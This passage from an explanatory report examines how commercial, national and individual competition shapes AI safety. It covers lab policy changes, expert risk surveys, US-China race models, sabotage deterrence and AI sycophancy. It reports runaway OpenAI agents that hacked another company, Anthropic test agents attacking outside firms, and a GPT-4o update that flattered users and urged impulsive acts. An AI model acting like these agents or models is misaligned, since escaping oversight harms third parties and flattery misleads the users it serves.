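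This episode doesn't show that competition was the cause. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results to itself. It may have judged, as Transformer did, that the model posed little danger, or it may have faced less pressure than American companies to publish such results. Whatever the reason, an American developer that wants to cut its own testing can now point to DeepSeek and argue that its own caution would achieve little.

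### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers publish safety policies in which they promise specific safeguards once their models reach certain levels of capability. Some of these promises depend on what other developers do. When OpenAI revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would announce the change.

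Anthropic had loosened its own policy by June 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping training while competitors went ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). The new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but it constrains the company considerably less than the old one did.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous model without safeguards is already available, a second developer's safeguards may protect few people while driving customers away. But a second model without safeguards gives criminals another tool. The company that would profit from relaxing its rules also decides whether the condition for relaxing them has been met.

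The effect of matching a rival's level of care also depends on which rival a company matches. Two developers can hold each other to a high standard by each promising to be as careful as the other, as assurances do in a coordination game. With ten developers, matching the most careful one raises standards, but a policy of matching the least careful one leads to a race to the bottom.

This is the clearest case of competition affecting safety rules, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. But it described the change as a pragmatic response to both politics and competition, and denied giving in to market pressure. Competition is also a convenient explanation for dropping a rule that has become expensive or hard to apply.

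Consistent with Kaplan's remark, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less constrained competitors. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic has still shown some restraint under the looser policy. It also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

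### The warnings of September 2026

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". He feared that Anthropic and its competitors were building self-improving systems that could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist who stayed at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Drake Thomas, who works on safety there, wrote that he would gladly give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. By the end of the week, the heads of four leading AI companies had agreed that development needed to slow down.

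Staff who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet before a stock-market listing, so these people probably meant what they wrote. But their estimates could still be wrong, and their sincerity does not show that rivalry created the danger, since a company without rivals might have built the same systems, perhaps a few years later.

The staff also had more recent reasons for alarm. In July, OpenAI discovered that more than 1,200 AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) had been out of its control for weeks. Some of them had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its test agents had attacked outside companies after it and a testing partner accidentally left them connected to the internet. Hurry makes such mistakes more likely, but new and complicated tests also go wrong when nobody is hurrying.

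Skeptics suspected that the companies' sudden caution was about money. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might delay its listing to focus on safety, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. But Dina (2026) had already reported in June, in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, that the company was considering a delay because Altman wanted to wait for a valuation of a trillion dollars. Altman could have had both motives, so the delay is weak evidence that the company was willing to give up money for safety.

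The companies also kept launching products. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then released two smaller models by October 7, the day OpenAI began to introduce a new version of ChatGPT. These releases are consistent with a race, though the companies may have planned some of them long before the warnings.

### When safety pays

Customers can reward a careful company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), and the company's growth is consistent with this. Courts can also make a careless company pay for the damage it does. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic listed lawsuits over harm from its models among the risks to its business. An insurer that has to cover such claims has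 a reason to charge careless companies more, which would turn a possible future loss into a yearly bill.

Reputation is a less precise incentive. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident with any developer's model could damage the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Every developer therefore has an interest in the others' safety, but a careless company bears only part of the damage from its mistakes, because careful companies can suffer for them too.

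In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much safety a market would produce when one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model lowers the agencies' costs but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving wrong legal advice about a cancellation, which damage the agency's reputation or lead to fines. Both the provider and the agencies can make mistakes rarer by collecting more data for safety training. The provider first chooses how much data to collect. The agencies then bargain with it over the access fee, add safety data of their own, and decide how much to sell.

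Suppose mistakes cost an agency S/x^β, where x is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot, S is how sensitive its profit is to mistakes, and β is how quickly more data reduces that cost. One more unit of data then saves it about βS/x^(1+β). If a unit costs λ, the agency wants x = (βS/λ)^(1/(1+β)) units, the amount at which the saving equals λ. With S = 100, β = 1 and λ = 1, it wants 10 units.

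The provider's data is less specific to travel, so n units are worth only n^ρ to an agency, where ρ is between 0 and 1, but every agency benefits from them. If ρ = 0.5, there are twelve agencies, and the provider also pays 1 per unit, the cheapest arrangement is for the provider to collect 36 units, which are worth 6 to each agency, and for each agency to add 4. The last unit the provider collects then saves the twelve agencies together as much as it costs.

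But the provider earns money from safety only through the access fee, and bargaining leaves it with only part of what it saves the agencies. If it keeps half, it stops at 9 units, which are worth 3 to each agency, and each agency adds 7. The chatbots are all as safe as before, but the provider buys 27 fewer units and the agencies together buy 36 more, because each of the twelve agencies now pays for improvements that the provider could have made once for all of them.

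The chatbots become less safe when the agencies add nothing because the provider already supplies more data than they would pay for. The chatbots' safety then depends on the provider's choice. The provider invests less than would maximize the industry's profit if it has little bargaining power and the agencies do not compete too fiercely.

Competition among the agencies usually raises spending on safety. An agency that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes sales from the others, so each spends more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. But fiercer competition also reduces the profit that depends on safety, which in some cases lowers total safety investment. In the model, a legal minimum standard never lowers that investment, but a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market.

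Tsoy's results are theoretical and cover frequent, fairly small errors that more data can reduce. The model leaves out catastrophes, and its main version has a single provider, so no developer can gain by releasing a model before another. The results support the claim that competition can improve safety among the firms that use AI, but they provide little evidence about the race between the companies that build the most capable models.

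The financial incentive to avoid harm almost disappears for the very worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay damages larger than everything it owns. thezvi jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform equally well if AI kills everyone. An investor choosing between them therefore has no financial reason to consider that possibility.

### How 272 experts rated the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), compares competition with other dangers of AI. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts from many countries about 24 risks, using three rounds of the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to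 catastrophic (5).

A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy. A $100 billion loss would be enormous but nowhere near as bad as a million deaths, since one company, Anthropic, raised more than that amount from its listing and an accompanying private sale.

The study defined competitive dynamics as a race between AI developers or "state-like actors" that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. If companies and governments simply continued as before, the experts' mean rating for its severity was 3.49, the same as for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks:

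| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with practical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | about 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | about 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | about 12% |

The fall from 16.6% to about 7% was among the largest in the study, perhaps because experts consider competition unusually easy to manage. But higher estimates also have more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They deliberately left the countermeasures vague, so participants may have imagined quite different policies.

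When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. Perhaps they thought of it as a cause of other dangers, since several commented that the pressure to race makes the most severe risks worse. A cyberattack using a badly tested model could count under competitive dynamics or under another risk, so adding the percentages would count some catastrophes twice.

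The percentages are averages of experts' personal judgments. The 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics, 12.0% to 21.6%, reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, but it doesn't account for an error that most of them share. The definition also combines companies with states, so readers can't tell from the 16.6% how much of the danger the experts attributed to commercial rivalry.

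## How does rivalry between states differ from rivalry between companies?

Companies compete under governments that can enforce their contracts, imprison their managers and fine them, which can stop two firms from releasing untested products. Governments have no such authority above them, so nobody can fine two great powers. When the leaders of the United States, China and Russia agreed on a "peace declaration" in November 2026, Vladimir Putin acknowledged that it would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

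Each government has to protect its own country, which causes trouble even if none of them wants a war. Suppose one government buys missiles purely for defense. Its neighbor can't be sure of that and buys missiles too, so the first country ends up poorer and no safer. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders can't tell preparations for attack from preparations for defense. Outsiders often can't tell them apart with AI, because a model that finds flaws in software so that its owner can repair them can find the same flaws in the software that runs another country's power grid.

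In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He may have been sincere, but an official in Beijing has to plan for the possibility that the United States will use its lead against China.

States also care more than companies about their relative position. If a deal earns one company $10 million and its rival $30 million, the first company is still $10 million richer. A government might refuse a similar deal in military strength, because the rival could use its larger gain against it. A state that slows down alone therefore stands to lose a lot. But if both sides add the same military strength, neither gains much, so states could lose less than companies do by slowing down together, since companies give up revenue. However, governments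 also want AI for medicine and economic growth, where one country's gain need not be another's loss.

States can use force. A government that fears losing a race can hack, blockade or bomb its rival, and it has to consider that the rival may do the same.

### Is it an arms race?

Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described the AI race between countries as a competition with no clear prize or finish line, although the phrase "arms race" suggests that governments are piling up weapons and that one of them will win. The article appeared in July 2025, the week President Donald Trump declared that America would win. American officials have disagreed about what winning means. Some of President Joe Biden's advisers believed that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would gain lasting dominance. That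 is a reason to keep chips from China. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said that winning meant that the world ran on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad.

Critics think talk of a race with China mainly helps the companies that promote it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that industry cited the threat from China to oppose a federal data protection law, antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability, and that the same argument later brought companies subsidies and other government support. OpenAI argued that national security required broad freedom to train models on copyrighted work.

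Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

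The companies' claims may be true even if the companies profit from them. Their forecasts are easier to check. *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, from the AI Now Institute, reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in 2017 that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and be better by 2025. In September 2026 Trump still claimed that the United States led by at least a year. The institute concedes that the rivalry has also hurt some American companies. Chip controls closed a huge market to Nvidia, which a government acting only on behalf of the industry would probably not have done.

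China may not be racing toward the same goal. Transformer pointed out in May 2026 that China's main AI plan did not mention AGI and focused on spreading AI through the economy. Beijing also had not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a serious state project would need. Chinese companies are nevertheless trying to match the best American models, and they made significant progress over the summer. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

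"Arms race" is a fair name for military competition in AI, in which each army tries to act faster than the other, but not for the use of AI in factories and hospitals. Using the term can also help start such a race. When the Trump administration published an AI plan that opened by announcing a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference complained that this made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

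### Chips, models and copied answers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies found that they could rent the same chips in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department released a rule against such rentals. The department also said they had been illegal since 2023.

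The new rule requires exporters to get a license if they know their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

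The H200 is still the best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get with a license, but they are ordering few. Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he said is probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If so, the export controls are slowing China now while giving it a strong reason to stop depending on American suppliers.

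China has also begun to restrict exports, proposing controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the ones that companies could not export at all, including AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, and high-performance AI agents for highly sensitive settings. Others would need a license, including the core technology of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Open-source technology that is already public would stay free of controls.

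The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, which fits the ban on exporting attack software. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that in recent years Beijing has used the same list for technologies, such as rare-earth processing, that give it leverage over other countries. Both motives are plausible. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, although the exact scope was still unsettled in late November.

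A third dispute is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported that month. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an American official who considered it the main reason why Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the money American companies spend on their models also helps their Chinese rivals, which makes the American lead less valuable than it seems.

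### What the presidents put in writing

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. Before the Washington summit, Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line" for AI emergencies. Bessent also wanted both sides to agree on the main dangers, and named AI agents that can't be controlled and hackers who don't work for any state, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. None of this was meant to slow either country's AI development. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

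After the talks in Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released afterwards contained this agreement ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded it, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

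| Meeting | Commitment | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | White House statement and official Chinese summary |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications | Both governments announced it |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI always remains under human control | Xi's words in the official Chinese account |
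| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions | None; Bessent described it in an interview |

The third entry comes from Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which carried an account by China's state news agency. The entry is too general to rule out any particular weapon.

Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first phrase would require human involvement even when a gun shoots down drones, while the second might let machines make most battlefield decisions. Neither government has explained which phrase applies or how anyone would check, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted.

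### Decisions faster than people can make them

Militaries have a strong reason to want the looser reading. Two opposing warships might each have software that picks a target in 5 seconds and an officer who takes 55 seconds to check it. If one navy drops the check, its ship fires 55 seconds sooner. The other navy then has to drop its own check or accept being hit first. Once both navies have dropped the check, neither has a speed advantage and no officer is checking the targets.

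Commanders can also lose control without anyone deciding to take it from them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on AI's recommendations unless armies clearly define which decisions belong to people. Officers could then remain formally in charge while adding very little to decisions, for example by approving every recommendation within two seconds.

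The United States also plans to expand its military's use of AI and drones through an Autonomous Warfare Command, which its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced in September 2026. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that June to preserve human judgment and skills in the armed forces, but Congress had not passed them by late November, according to Frudd.

But speed isn't always worth the risk. A government gains nothing from software that starts a war by mistake, and a country has time to think if its submarines can strike back after an attack. That may be why states found it easiest to promise human control over nuclear weapons. The promise would become harder to keep if AI made submarines easy to find, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared. The evidence is thinner for other weapons. Liao himself said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate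 a war.

### Two models of a race between states

Models of racing states, like models of racing firms, depend heavily on their assumptions about the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) concludes that even a gigantic shared catastrophe would not deter two states from racing to deploy AGI.

In this model, a deployed system is safe with probability π, and it is then worth V to the state that deployed it. If it isn't safe, it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. Deploying costs I. In the simplest version, the other state gets nothing from a success but suffers the same catastrophe:

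- Deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − π)D.

If π = 0.5, V = 100, D = 400 and I = 10 (invented numbers), deploying first is worth 50 − 200 − 10 = −160, and letting the rival deploy is worth −200. Both are terrible, but deploying first is better by 40. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the payoffs become −1,960 and −2,000, and the difference is still 40. The expected harm from the catastrophe cancels out because a state suffers it whether it or its rival deploys first.

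With these numbers, a state prefers to go first whenever V is above I/π, which is 20. But deploying has a positive expected value for that state only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 420. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". With the larger catastrophe, this region runs from 20 to 4,020.

A state has even more reason to go first if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If it thinks that its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 30%, letting the rival deploy is worth −280 instead of −200, and the advantage of going first rises from 40 to 120. The extra 80 grows in proportion to D, so the leaders who worry most about a catastrophe may be in the greatest hurry, provided that they trust their own side more.

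Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence, under which a state that holds its fire can expect to survive. Holding back in the AGI race brings no such safety, because the rival deploys instead. One remedy is to share the prize, though it is hard to see who would make the winner do so. In the example, the states would wait until deployment was worth the risk to both of them together only if the follower got about 49% of the prize.

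*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. The chance of a catastrophe is 15% if a state that raced wins and zero if a state that paused wins. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and in a catastrophe both states lose C. In the harshest version, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.

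Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's odds. In one of the paper's settings, it raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 82% for evenly matched states. If C is 3, so that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a win is good, the formulas give these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **State races** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each of two evenly matched states does best by matching its rival. This is a coordination game, and a moratorium can last if both states expect it to. Below that range both race, and above it both pause whatever the other does. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the prize, the range falls to between about 0.8 and 5.9. A pause should therefore be easier to sustain when rivals can quickly copy a lead, for example by distillation.

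A large lead creates a different problem. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. At C = 3, the stronger state pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state races, since cutting corners is its best chance of winning. Trump drew the opposite conclusion from America's lead. In this example, the stronger state refuses to pause only if it expects its rival to race and estimates that C is below about 1.35.

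The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about whether holding back reduces the danger. In Tan's model, a state that holds back lets its rival deploy an equally risky system. If both states got 0 when neither deployed, a state that trusted its rival to wait would wait too, rather than accept −160. Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause makes the winner's system safe. If the system were equally dangerous with or without a pause, C would cancel out of their model too, and racing would always be the better choice.

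Neither assumption is realistic. Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which both states hold off. In the other model, a pause removes all danger and the delay does no harm, though safety researchers might spend years on the problem without solving it. Much depends on whether each government could check that the other had stopped. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would make a race less intense while the rival was far from success, but near the end it might push the weaker state to deploy an unsafe system in self-defense.

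Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite opinion polls, open letters by scientists and Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so the order is weak evidence of a lasting trend. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

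### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

Both models leave out the possibility that a state stops its rival by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a strategy on that possibility. It assumes that no major power would let another win the AI race, though two months earlier Wang had bought a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War".

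If one state tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could spy on the project and secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its data centers or power supply with cyberweapons, and finally with bombs. A state that expects this has little reason to start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect devastating retaliation. They think states already have the means to carry out these attacks, and they want to make the standoff more stable by having governments tell each other how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and accept some inspection.

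In Tan's example, a state that lets its rival deploy can expect a payoff of −200. If it can reliably disable the rival's project, it loses only what it spends on sabotage. The rival knows it would then spend 10 on a system it never gets to use. This makes it safe to hold back again, as in the nuclear standoff.

This works only if governments can see what their rivals are doing. A missile launch is easy to detect, but a decisive improvement in an AI model may be a few lines of code, and progress may come in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A government could wait for certainty and act too late, or act on suspicion and destroy an ordinary commercial data center.

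Sabotage may also achieve little. Engineers can copy a model, restart a spoiled training run and spread the work over many sites. Some of those sites may be in other countries; Chinese companies, for example, have rented chips abroad. An attacker might therefore have to strike a neutral state to delay its rival by a few months.

The most serious objection is that bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country is an act of war. The threat won't deter leaders who think a rival would never take that risk, and it gives leaders who believe it a reason to hide their projects, protect them and finish sooner. That would create the security dilemma again, because other governments would see a secret, fortified project and fear that it threatens them.

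Accidents add to the danger. In 2026, OpenAI's runaway agents hacked another company without any government ordering it. A state whose data center came under a similar attack might take it for the start of a sabotage campaign, and would have to decide quickly whether to believe a rival who called on the incident line to deny it.

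## How do individuals compete with and through AI?

Companies and governments usually know their rivals and can try to make a deal with them, but job applicants rarely know who else has applied. They can't agree to write their cover letters without AI, even if they would all like to. If using AI gives an applicant an edge over those who don't, each applicant has a reason to use it.

A contest is positional when the reward depends on a person's rank and not on how well they do in absolute terms. If ten people apply for one job, better application letters may help the employer choose, but only one person gets the job, however good all ten letters are.

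### Ten applicants for one job

Suppose ten equally good people apply for a job that is worth $5,000 more to each of them than their next-best option. If all ten send ordinary letters, each has a 10% chance, worth $500. An AI tool costs $50 and makes a letter twice as likely to win as an ordinary one. With these invented numbers, the applicants can expect the following:

| Who uses the tool | Chance of a user | Chance of a non-user | Expected gain of a user, after paying $50 | Expected gain of a non-user |
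|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 10% | – | $500 |
| One applicant | 18.2% | 9.1% | $859 | $455 |
| Nine applicants | 10.5% | 5.3% | $476 | $263 |
| All ten | 10% | – | $450 | – |

The first person to buy the tool gains $359, and the last person without it gains $187 by buying it. So all ten buy it, and each ends up $50 poorer than if nobody had, which makes this a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

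If a free AI tool saves each of ten job applicants an hour of writing, all ten are better off. But they may spend that hour on more applications. If everyone applies for twice as many jobs, each letter is half as likely to succeed, and employers have twice as many letters to read.

The example leaves out differences in ability. A letter can help an employer find the best applicant, and if AI makes all letters look alike, the job may go to a less able applicant.

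### When every letter looks tailored

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for a task with a price and a short letter. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, they could compare the market before and after its release.

The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers filled almost the same share of jobs, so each application was 45% as likely to succeed as before. This matches the example, but AI may not have caused all of the change. Applications per freelancer rose by about a quarter, while the number of freelancers applying rose by almost half, and some of the new freelancers may have joined for reasons unrelated to AI.

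The evidence about the letters themselves is stronger. A freelancer who writes about the details of a task has spent some effort on it, and Galdin and Silbert argue that this effort is easier for able workers. They had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, giving most weight to how well a letter fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by about $26. By the spring of 2024, scores had risen, and the same advantage was equivalent to a price cut of about $15. Among letters from the website's own AI tool, those with higher scores had taken less time.

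Before ChatGPT, employers paid more for signs that an applicant had read the job description, but they paid no measurable premium for general qualities such as clear grammar and a professional tone. AI may therefore help a good programmer who writes poor English less than expected.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no letters. Employers hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Able freelancers tend to ask for more money, and an employer who can't recognize ability has little reason to pay it. Employers as a group lost nothing, because the lower wages made up for the weaker hires.

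The ten invented applicants all lost the same $50, but in the simulation the most able freelancers lost and the least able gained. The real change by 2024 was probably smaller, since employers still gave the letters some weight. The effect should also be weaker for permanent jobs, where employers can interview and test applicants.

### Twice as much code

Colleagues may compete for promotions or to keep their jobs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double their output within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they are added.

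The company reached the target after ten months. Active developers made an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise may have had other causes, and He et al. attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI when they compared developers only with colleagues in the same month. The announcement itself had little effect on output, which rose when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use.

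The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, though the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

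Each code reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses flaws that nobody has found yet.

This was only partly a contest for rank, because a company with more software has more to sell. But when everyone else doubles their output, a developer who does the same gains no lead, and one who keeps to the old pace looks half as productive.

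It is also unclear how much of the extra code benefits anyone outside the company. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous ones. According to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

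Demirer and colleagues argue that human bottlenecks limit how much AI raises output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. Suppose that software needs coding and human judgment in equal measure. In a standard economic formula with this elasticity, 2.8 times as much coding raises output by about 24% if the amount of judgment stays the same. Unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%.

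They also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Here the competition does look positional, since people have limited time for apps and a new one may mostly take users from the others. Those users may still be better off if they switched because the new app was better.

### Choosing the assistant that agrees

People also influence AI by choosing which assistant to use. If they prefer a sycophantic one, meaning one that tends to flatter and agree with its user, a developer that makes its model more candid may lose them to a rival.

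In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During part of its training, a model writes answers, several signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

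User approval then also influenced the decision to release the update. A small number of users tried it beforehand and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. After the release, it found that the model was validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

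Users can also make it harder for a company to retire a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and Altman soon promised to bring the old model back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. These users had told OpenAI that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and the company took this into account in its next models, TechRadar reported. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to Fortune (2026). A small but devoted group may therefore have influenced the models that everyone else uses. An assistant can be warm without flattering people, and can still tell them when they are wrong.

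Experiments published in 2026 seem to disagree about whether users still push models toward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Stanford University (2026) reported that participants trusted the sycophantic answers more and said they were more likely to return for similar advice. They also became less willing to apologize to the person they had quarreled with. This is an externality, because part of the harm falls on someone who never used the chatbot.

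Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to praise its objective advice.

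But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no evidence that people wanted extra flattery. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about things like investments and charitable giving, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, a difference that could be due to chance.

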